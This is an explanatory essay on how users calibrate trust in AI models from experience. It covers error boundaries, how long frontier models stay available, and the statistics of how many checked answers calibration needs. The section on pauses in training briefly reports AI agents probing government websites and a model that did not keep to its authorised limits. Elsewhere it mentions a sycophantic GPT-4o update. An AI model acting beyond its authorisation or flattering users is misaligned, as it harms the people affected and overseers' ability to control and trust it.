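# Rapid AI model releases and the limits of trust learned from experience

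## What does it mean to calibrate trust in a model from experience?

Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a user believes an AI system to be and how reliable it is, both overall and for each kind of task. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field have applied it to automation in cockpits, ships and factories. The most familiar way to judge a system's reliability is to use the system and notice when it goes wrong. That takes time, and companies now replace their most capable AI models every few months.

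*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented example. A doctor uses an AI system that is 95% accurate to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge, and enrols those patients in a costly support programme. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes new errors on elderly patients. She does not know this and might take the wrong action for some of them. The upgrade is a success if judged by accuracy alone, which is how developers usually judge upgrades, according to Microsoft's plain-language account of the same research, *Creating better AI partners* (2019).

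Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are elderly, that the old version made 50 errors, all on younger patients, and that the new version makes 20, all on elderly ones. The doctor accepts every prediction about an elderly patient and works through the younger patients' files herself. If her own work is sound, she caught all 50 errors before the update. After the update, she accepts all 20 errors and still spends her time on 800 files that the system gets right.

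A new error, or negative flip, is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues introduce the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 930 out of 950, or about 98%. Even when the score is high, new errors can cause harm if they occur in cases the user has stopped checking.

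### Trust, reliance and the error boundary

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, in whole or in part, without redoing the work. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. People's reliance on a system doesn't always match their trust in it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

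People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who failed to take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call relying on automation inappropriately "misuse" and rejecting its capabilities "disuse".

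To avoid both, a user needs some idea of where the system fails. The error boundary separates the inputs a system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function f(x, h(x)), which is true if the system's output h(x) is correct for input x and false otherwise. The user's mental model is her idea of where that boundary lies. In its simplest form it is another function, m(x′), which is true for the inputs on which she trusts the system. Here x′ stands for the features she can see, which may differ from the features the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the system has access to recent trends in his physiology.

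A user who trusts the model when it is wrong accepts a mistake. If she distrusts it when it is right, she overrides a correct answer or does work she could have skipped.

Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. A system that fails only on young patients with low blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also fails on older patients with high blood pressure. Bansal and colleagues call the simpler kind parsimonious. They also distinguish clean boundaries from stochastic ones, where the same description fits some successes and some failures. A boundary can be stochastic because the system distinguishes cases that look identical to the user, or because the outcome itself is partly unpredictable. Boundaries are also harder to learn when each case has more features, because more rules are possible. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that researchers have compared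 different patterns of error surprisingly little.

### Average accuracy is only part of it

A user can know a system's average accuracy exactly and still not know when to rely on it. If a system is 95% accurate and its errors are random, she can either accept one mistake in 20 or check every answer. If all the errors fall on one recognisable kind of case, she can check only those cases and accept the rest.

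Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Suppose the model is right more often about some groups of cases than others, and an explanation reveals this pattern. A user can then anticipate which cases the model is likely to get right, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. They conclude that what people call trust in a model's correctness is really trust that they have access to the pattern separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

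In Lee and See's terms, calibration is the correspondence between a person's level of trust and the automation's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time. Functional specificity means that trust differs between a system's functions and modes, and temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen. The doctor had good functional specificity, since she trusted the system on elderly patients in particular, but she lacked temporal specificity because she had no signal of changes in the system's capability.

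Robert Hoffman, a researcher whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones or ones with several high-resolution images. He knows when the software has been upgraded, and after every upgrade his trust in many of its functions becomes tentative again.

### Warranted trust and where it comes from

A belief about a system can be right by luck, so Jacovi and colleagues ask what caused it. They define trust in terms of a "contract", a specific thing the user trusts the system to do, such as predict correctly or not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. Trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust, so that changing the capability would change the trust. They give a polished interface as an example of a cause that doesn't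 warrant trust. A developer with a large budget may well produce both a good model and a good interface, but a user who trusted the model because of its interface would still trust it after someone had ruined its predictions.

An experiment can test how much of a person's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure the person's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. When a provider replaces a model, it makes the same kind of change to the model for every user at once.

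The doctor trusted the old version's predictions about elderly patients because of its record, so her trust was warranted. Right after the update, she has the same trust in the new version, which did nothing to cause it. On the causal definition, that trust is unwarranted, even if the new version happens to be perfect on elderly patients. The old version's record does seem to be some evidence about the new one, since the same developer built both, perhaps from much the same data. But the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the old error boundary carries over, which the user cannot determine by thinking about the old version.

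Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic and extrinsic causes of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system reaches its answers and finding that its reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor because she cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. Trust learned from experience is extrinsic, and there are several alternatives to relying on experience.

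A user's own experience comes from the cases she actually handles, but she cannot choose which ones turn up, and for some of them she never learns the right answer. An evaluation on a test set has known answers, and it can be designed to test one contract, such as equal performance across races, but its cases may not resemble the user's. Testimony is quicker than either. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) deals with short statements, shown to end-users, about how a system performs on particular groups of cases. Such a statement about elderly patients would have prevented the doctor's mistake if somebody had tested the new version on them and she had believed the result.

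Experience, test results and testimony of this sort all concern one version of a model, and all need renewing when that version is replaced. Trust in an institution can last longer. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing anything about the individual. A user might likewise trust a developer to release only sound updates. Jacovi and colleagues regard this as trust between people, with the model as a go-between. They leave it out of their theory and say that their definition of "warranted" does not apply to it. Trusting a developer also does little to help a user predict which tasks its latest model will fail on.

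### Versions and what surrounds them

People can easily be wrong about which model they have experience with. A version is one particular trained model, and a product can keep its name while the version changes. Someone who opens the same chat app in spring and in autumn may be using two different versions, much as two students with the same textbook may own different editions.

A snapshot is a model version whose identifier, according to the provider, will always refer to the same model. If an accountant's office enters a snapshot's dated name in the software that reads its invoices, the same model should read them next month as this month. An alias is an identifier that the provider may redirect to a newer version. If the office instead enters a name ending in "latest", a different model might start reading the invoices without anyone in the office changing the software. Version pinning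 means choosing a snapshot and staying on it. This works until the snapshot's retirement, the date after which the provider no longer offers it through the product.

The user's experience also depends on the system layer, which is everything around the model that shapes the output, such as instructions, filters, search, tools and the routing that chooses which model handles a request. A chat assistant that gets a train time wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday may contain the same model on both days, with a web search added overnight. The user cannot tell from the answers alone which part has changed. A silent update is a change that affects the behaviour of a system in use and that the provider does not disclose with a named version and date.

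### When a check can replace trust

Calibration matters little when an answer is quick to check. A user who asks for an anagram of "listen" and gets "silent" does not need to judge how reliable the system is at anagrams.

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the effort of a check that reliably finds and fixes an error, with L and c in the same units. Relying on the answer without a check loses (1 − p)L on average, so the user should check whenever the error rate, 1 − p, is higher than c/L. If a check takes one minute and a mistake is as bad as losing 100 minutes, the threshold is 1%. She should then check whether she thinks the system is 80% or 95% accurate. If the check takes ten minutes, the threshold rises to 10%, and she should check at 80% accuracy but not at 95%.

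Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on trust. If people can easily do a task themselves, they do not depend on the system, so asking whether they trust it reveals little. For one collection of language datasets, they drew an "effort boundary" at texts of about 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take a few minutes to read. Only two or three of the datasets involved both that much effort and consequences serious enough to make trust a meaningful question. They add that an easy task can still call for trust if the stakes are high, since a quick check sometimes misses an error.

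Each answer a user checks is also evidence about how reliable the system is. This evidence accumulates fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check, which is where the user has the least need to predict reliability. A user who asks for a summary of a 300-page contract badly needs that prediction but has few checked answers to base it on.

### What learning from experience requires

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when practice produces real skill and when it produces only confidence. One was known for research on biases and the other for research on experts, but they found that they mostly agreed. For practice to produce skill, the environment must contain valid cues and people must have an adequate opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect infections before blood tests came back positive, because infections have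 early signs and the nurses had seen many infants. Stock traders have less chance to develop this kind of skill, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. Kahneman and Klein also stress that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same, so people can't rely on feeling certain to tell skill from illusion.

Learning the error boundary of an AI system requires, among other things, informative feedback. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or absent. Their example of a wicked environment is that of an early 20th-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before making his forecast, and his hands infected them with the disease he predicted.

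The readmission case has a milder form of the same problem. When the system predicts that a patient will return, the doctor enrols him in a programme that makes a return less likely. If he then stays well, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Users can also stop getting feedback altogether. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after an early bad result and so never find out that they judged it too harshly. For example, someone who stops using an AI system for translation after one embarrassing letter won't find out if its other translations would have been good.

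The other condition is that the system stays the same long enough for the lesson to be useful. Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which she applies the lesson, and ask whether the two match. In their example, a personnel manager knows from experience how well a test predicts job performance, but does not realise that the local university has since lowered its admission standards and no longer sends highly qualified applicants. People tend to assume that the two settings match, and when they differ systematically, more past cases may not help. A second year with the old version would have made the doctor more confident without preparing her any better for the new one.

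What counts as "long enough" depends on how many checked answers the user needs and how quickly they arrive. Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing learning environment can still be kind if people can infer how it changes from what they have already seen, as they do with the seasons. For AI users, the equivalent would be some regularity in how versions differ, such as a new version always keeping what the old one got right. The doctor's replacement system didn't do this, because it got wrong some of what the old one had got right.

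## How long does a frontier model stay available?

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Most of OpenAI's recent frontier models have stayed in ChatGPT for four to six months. Developers who build software on the same models usually have access to them for more than a year.

### Lifetimes in ChatGPT

The table shows how long OpenAI offered seven models in ChatGPT. Most retirement dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The retirement date for GPT-5.5 comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces OpenAI's notes, and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). Some release dates come from the model's identifier for developers and can differ by a day or so from the launch in ChatGPT.

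| Model | Release | Retirement from ChatGPT | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 641 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 497 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 May 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 275 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 118 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (announced) | 167 |

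GPT-4o was available for 641 days, apart from a short break in August 2025. Every model in the table from GPT-5 onwards was available for less than 200 days. These figures are also the longest that anyone could have used each model. Someone who first tried GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026 had less than three months with it. Its 167 days also cover more than one version, because OpenAI updated the model in August without changing its name, as it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

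A user can easily miss a model's retirement. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, so someone who came back to an old conversation got the next answer from a different model.

Organisations sometimes keep access to a model for longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular jobs.

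OpenAI now plans, in principle, to retire models two generations back as new ones arrive. It said so when it announced the end of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発*, a Japanese news report. The number in a model's name identifies its generation, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* explains. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 have followed GPT-5.6, which would put it two generations back, but there is also a GPT-6.1, so OpenAI doesn't seem to count strictly.

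Under this rule, a model stays available for roughly two gaps between releases plus a notice period. OpenAI took 467 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, which it introduced on its home page on 17 November 2026. That period had seven gaps, averaging 67 days, if GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, which came out two days apart, count as one release and GPT-6.1 is left out. Two such gaps plus 30 days' notice make 164 days, close to the 167 that GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available.

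### Lifetimes for developers

Developers' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). Providers keep models in their APIs longer than OpenAI keeps them in ChatGPT, partly because replacing a model can break a customer's software. The OpenAI dates below come from the company's current list of API shutdowns and an earlier list, *Deprecations*. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro date comes from Google's *Model versions*.

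| Model | Release | Retirement from the API | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first snapshot) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 893 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 640 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 504 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
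| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | Not before 16 October 2026 | At least 486 |

GPT-5.1 differs most between the two tables, with 118 days in ChatGPT and 504 in the API. A company that built a tool on it can gather experience for more than four times as long as someone who used it in the chat app.

A model can also leave the API before it leaves the chat app. GPT-4.5 left the API in July 2025, but paying ChatGPT users could still choose it until June 2026. In the API it was a "preview", a model that the provider offers without promising long-term support. Gemini 3 Pro was also a preview. Google released it in November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, less than four months later, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated* (Jessie, 2026), a software vendor's migration guide.

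Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model. The date for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 5 February 2027. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly one year, and Claude Opus 3, released in early 2024, for about 22 months. Anthropic listed 17 active models in November 2026, so developers can stay with an older model long after a better one appears.

The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Amazon and Google resell Claude models and set their own schedules for some of them. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, pointed out that one Google platform listed 20 October 2026 for that model while another had announced no date.

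### How much warning users get

Notice matters for calibration because it gives users time to compare a model with its replacement before the model is withdrawn. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI may also give less notice when safety or legal compliance requires it.

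OpenAI hasn't always given the full six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would remove the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its list of shutdowns gives no reason for the shorter period.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it gave 61 days for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google lists retirement dates by model. The minimum notice for its preview models is two weeks, according to a reply in the Google forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*.

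OpenAI has given varying amounts of notice before retiring models from ChatGPT. It gave 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, and is giving about a month for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got three months. GPT-4o got only 15 days, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

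### Availability and leadership

A model can stop being the best long before its developer retires it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index. It counted 17 changes of lead on this index from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

Users can keep using a model after another one takes the lead. People who stay with GPT-5.6 Sol until its retirement will have had almost 24 weeks with it, more than three times the median time a model spends in the lead. But someone who always wants the top-ranked model would have to switch about every seven weeks, often to a different company's product. So how much experience people get with one model depends partly on how much they want the best one. For a task that the current model already does well, a slightly higher position on a general index may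 be worth less than knowing where the current model fails.

Providers encourage developers to switch to newer models before requiring it. Anthropic already labels Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, "Legacy" because Claude Fable 5.1 has succeeded it. The label means that Fable 5 will get no more updates and that Anthropic may later set a retirement date, but developers can still use it for now.

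### Why providers retire models

OpenAI and Anthropic both retire models to free up computing capacity. A provider has to keep a model loaded on expensive chips to answer requests, even if few people use it. Anthropic retires models to make room for new releases. OpenAI gave a similar reason for retiring GPT-5.6 and added that the freed capacity would let more people use its stronger models.

Low use makes it easier to justify retiring a model. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most had moved to GPT-5.2. Critics disputed what that figure meant. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* describes one who argued that use had fallen because GPT-5.2 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall.

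This objection has some force, because only paying subscribers could choose between models at the time. Suppose one user in 20 pays. If OpenAI's 0.1% was a share of all users, it would be 2% of those who could pick GPT-4o. That is still a small share, but it better reflects demand among people who had the choice.

OpenAI has also argued that retiring old API models improves reliability and makes it simpler for developers to choose. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements force users who value a particular model to switch, and that researchers lose models they were comparing with others. It has committed to keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers since retiring it in January 2026, and to developers on request. But users can't go back to most retired Claude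 models to check whether the replacement is worse at something.

### How users responded

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Some had told the company that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to switch models for tasks such as developing creative ideas. When OpenAI announced the final retirement in January 2026, people protested again, many under the hashtag #keep4o.

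Much of this was about style and attachment, which are different from reliability. GPT-4o also had a well-known fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it "sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users even when they were wrong (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-5, GPT-4o and other older models*). Such a model can be pleasant to use and still give users too much confidence in its answers.

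Some complaints were about particular abilities. According to ABP Live, Altman admitted that GPT-5.2 did not write as well as it could have because OpenAI had concentrated on coding, reasoning and mathematics. A writer who had learned what to expect from an earlier model could therefore have found the newer one worse at the task she used it for.

Users responded similarly to GPT-5.6's retirement. Infobae found hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Some users complained that GPT-6 condensed texts too much and lost nuance, and others found GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable for cybersecurity work. ASCII.jp describes people who used it as a creative partner and felt that moving their documents and settings to a new model wouldn't reproduce what they had built up. Reddit users suggested that OpenAI keep old models available with usage limits or for an extra charge.

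These reactions suggest that some people had formed views about what the old model was good at and expected to have to start again with the new one. They don't show how many users were worse off, because people who are content with a new model have little reason to post about it. The users who believed GPT-5.6 Sol was more reliable for cybersecurity might also have been wrong.

### What could slow the pace

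OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that it paused training of its latest models again in September, after its AI agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

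These interruptions haven't clearly slowed releases so far. GPT-6 began rolling out on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 followed 75 days later. That gap is slightly longer than the 67-day average and about the same as the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Any effect might come later, because a pause in training delays models that are months from release.

Governments can also delay releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July 2026 after the US administration had asked it to hold the model back, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" that led to many changes.

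However, competition encourages companies to release new models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, four weeks after GPT-5.1. BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* presents the release as an urgent response to rivals, especially Google. Releases were still close together in November 2026. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen generally available on 12 November. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 five days later.

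If OpenAI keeps to its two-generation rule, slower releases will give users longer with each model. Doubling the average gap between releases to 134 days would keep a model in ChatGPT for nearly 300 days, less than half as long as GPT-4o was available. But if computing capacity becomes scarcer, OpenAI might retire old models sooner than the rule requires.

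## How many checked answers does calibration need?

GPT-5.6 Sol's 167 days in ChatGPT include about 119 working days. Whether a user can learn how far to trust the model in that time depends largely on how many of its answers she checks.

One way to find the minimum number of checked answers is to imagine a user who is an ideal statistician, recording every result and concluding only what the results support. Real users will probably need more, because they mostly have to add up a system's errors in their heads over many uses. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes this as a hard learning problem.

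Suppose she works in an office and uses the model for six kinds of task: summarising contracts, translating letters, reading invoices, writing spreadsheet formulas, answering customers and looking up regulations. Each working day she gets five checked answers, meaning outputs she has found to be right or wrong, spread evenly over the six kinds. This assumption of 25 checked answers a week is generous. People sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 25 messages per user per week, so the average user would have to check every reply to match her.

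### The sample-size formula

Suppose the model gets a fraction p of her contract summaries wrong. After n checks, she estimates p by the share of those summaries that contained an error. Luck moves this share up or down, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. If n is large enough, her estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. She wants that distance to be w, so she sets 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to w and solves for n:

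n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

Here n is the number of checked answers she needs for one kind of task, p is the error rate she expects and w is the margin of error she will accept. The figure 1.96 is for 95% confidence, and 99% would raise it to 2.58. Medical researchers use the same formula to plan surveys of how common a disease is, as Naing, Nordin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators*.

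If p is 10% and w is 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or just over 138, so she needs 139 checked answers. For six kinds of task she needs 834, which take her 167 working days. GPT-5.6 Sol will be available for 167 calendar days, of which she works 119. By the time it leaves ChatGPT, she will have 595 checked answers, about 99 of each kind, and a margin of about 6 points instead of 5. Someone using GPT-5.1 through the API for its full 504 days would have about 360 working days and could finish before the halfway point.

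A margin of 10 points requires only 35 answers per kind and 42 working days in total. That leaves her 77 working days to use what she has learned, but she knows only that the error rate is probably between 0% and 20%.

| Expected error rate and margin | Checked answers per kind | Six kinds | Working days at five a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ± 10 points | 35 | 210 | 42 |
| 10% ± 5 points | 139 | 834 | 167 |
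| 10% ± 2.5 points | 554 | 3,324 | 665 |
| 4% ± 2 points | 369 | 2,214 | 443 |
| 2% ± 1 point | 753 | 4,518 | 904 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. The last two rows also show that a more reliable model takes more checked answers to measure, because the margin must shrink with the error rate. A margin of 5 points is useless for an error rate of 2%, and for rates below 10% Naing and colleagues recommend a margin of at most half the expected rate, even in small studies. By that standard, measuring a 2% error rate takes more than five times as many answers as measuring a 10% error rate.

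To use the formula, she needs a value for p before she knows p. *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons, suggests assuming 50%. This value makes p(1 − p) largest and gives about 400 answers for a margin of 5 points. Naing and colleagues advise against this shortcut because rare events need a much smaller margin, for which even 400 answers are too few.

For small samples, the formula also gives intervals that are slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations of AI models and found that with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors in the sample, the interval has zero width, as if the user knew the error rate exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples. If the user finds four errors in 35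 answers, the Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 26%.

She could learn the model's average error rate across all six kinds much sooner, since 139 answers take only 28 working days. But the average doesn't help her decide whether to check contracts or invoices, and 139 answers include only about 23 of each kind, too few to estimate each kind's error rate precisely. If a sample of 20 contains four errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 40% at 90% confidence, according to a worked example by NIST, the US standards agency.

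### Rare failures and the rule of three

Now suppose she sees no errors in n answers. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication.

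If she checks 300 answers and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%. To show this for all six kinds of task, she would need to check 1,800 answers, which would take 360 working days. She has 119 days, so even if she finds no failures, she can show only that the error rate for each kind is below about 3%.

She can stop checking once the error rate is below c/L, where c is the effort of a check and L is the loss from a mistake. By the rule of three, she needs 3L/c correct answers in a row to show this. Each check takes effort c, so the total effort is 3L, three times the loss from a single mistake, however quick the checks are. For invoices, where a check takes one minute and a mistake loses her 100 minutes, that is 300 checks, or five hours. If a mistake in a contract loses her 10,000 minutes and a check still takes one minute, she needs 30,000 checks,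 which would take 6,000 working days at five a day.

This may be too cautious, because she could base her decision on the error rate she expects, which is lower than the upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for doing so in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. If she starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, she should expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n correct answers. That falls below c/L after about L/c checks, a third as many as the upper limit requires. For the contracts, this still means 10,000 checks, which would take 2,000 working days.

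The same arithmetic applies to testing self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, concluded that test drives alone can't show that such cars rarely kill people. Showing a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of driving without a fatal crash, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate per mile.

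A failure that occurs once in a million requests will probably never happen to the office worker, but it would happen about 2,500 times a day across ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from smaller tests to estimate how often such failures will occur, on the grounds that test sets of billions of queries with known answers are impractical.

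### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every task as independent. Five questions about the same contract aren't five independent tests, because a contract that leads the model to one error may lead it to another. Naing and colleagues multiply the sample size by a "design effect" when a sample comes in groups like this. A standard approximation is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers in each group and r is the correlation between them. With five questions per contract and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2, so she needs 278 answers instead of 139.

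It also assumes that she checks correctly. If the true error rate is 10% and she misses a fifth of the errors, she will measure 8%. More checks won't correct this, and they will make her more confident in the wrong figure. If she mistakes good answers for bad ones, her estimate will be too high. When failures are rare, missed errors matter more than false alarms, because a false alarm would spoil a perfect record and prompt her to look again. When a drug trial reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If she notices only half of all errors, 300 apparently correct answers show that the error rate is below 2%, and she needs 600 to show that it is below 1%.

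Finally, the mix of tasks within each kind has to stay the same. Suppose the model gets 4% of short contracts and 28% of long ones wrong. If a quarter of her contracts are long, her overall error rate is 10%. If half are long, it rises to 16%. A shift towards short contracts would lower it, but users who come to trust a system may well give it harder work, and a record built on easier tasks would then make the model look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that among requests to Codex, its coding agent, those for more than eight hours of human work were growing fastest, from a low base. The error rate for a given task also has to stay the same, and it may not if the provider adjusts the model during use.

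### How to manage with fewer answers

If ten colleagues each check five answers a day and pool their results, they will have 834 in 17 working days and 1,800 in 36. They must all use the same model version and settings and agree on what counts as an error. Even then, one person's results may not apply to another. Anthropic found that sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject, although the difference between intermediate and expert users was modest. A beginner who relies on an expert's record may therefore expect too much.

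She also needs fewer answers if the errors follow a simple pattern. Suppose she has 64 possible rules for where the model fails, such as "scanned documents" or "anything with a table", and one of them is exactly right. A rule that is wrong about more than 5% of her cases has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of fitting n checked answers. The chance that any of the 63 other rules is this bad and still fits is at most 63 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 140. So 140 answers in total, or 28 working days, are enough to learn where the model fails on all six kinds of task with 95% accuracy. This only works if the errors follow one of the rules exactly. If the model fails on some scanned documents and not others, no rule of this sort fits and she has to estimate error rates again.

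Often she doesn't need a precise error rate, because she only has to decide whether to check. If a check takes ten minutes and a mistake loses her 100, checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 10%. If the true rate is 9% and she keeps checking, she wastes an average of one minute per answer. If it is 30% and she doesn't check, she loses an average of 20 minutes per answer, but she will find out quickly, because the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only about 3%. The decision takes longest to settle when the true rate is close to the threshold, where a wrong choice wastes the least time.

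A coarse decision needs fewer checked answers when the error rates it has to distinguish are further apart. In an example from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a factory manager wants to notice if the share of defective products rises from 10% to 20%. If he accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the rise, he needs to inspect about 102 items, or 112 with a correction for approximation. Checking 102 answers for each of six kinds of task would take the office worker 123 working days, which is still more than she has. Distinguishing 10% from 30% requires 30 answers per kind by the same formula, which would take her 36 working days.

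Prior knowledge can replace some of the evidence. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues start from the assumption that this risk is probably similar to the old agent's and almost certainly less than five times as high. The assumption carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, but it lowers the limit to 0.11%. The lower limit is only as reliable as the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one, and someone who applies this method to a new AI model has to assume that it resembles its predecessor.

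### Long agent tasks

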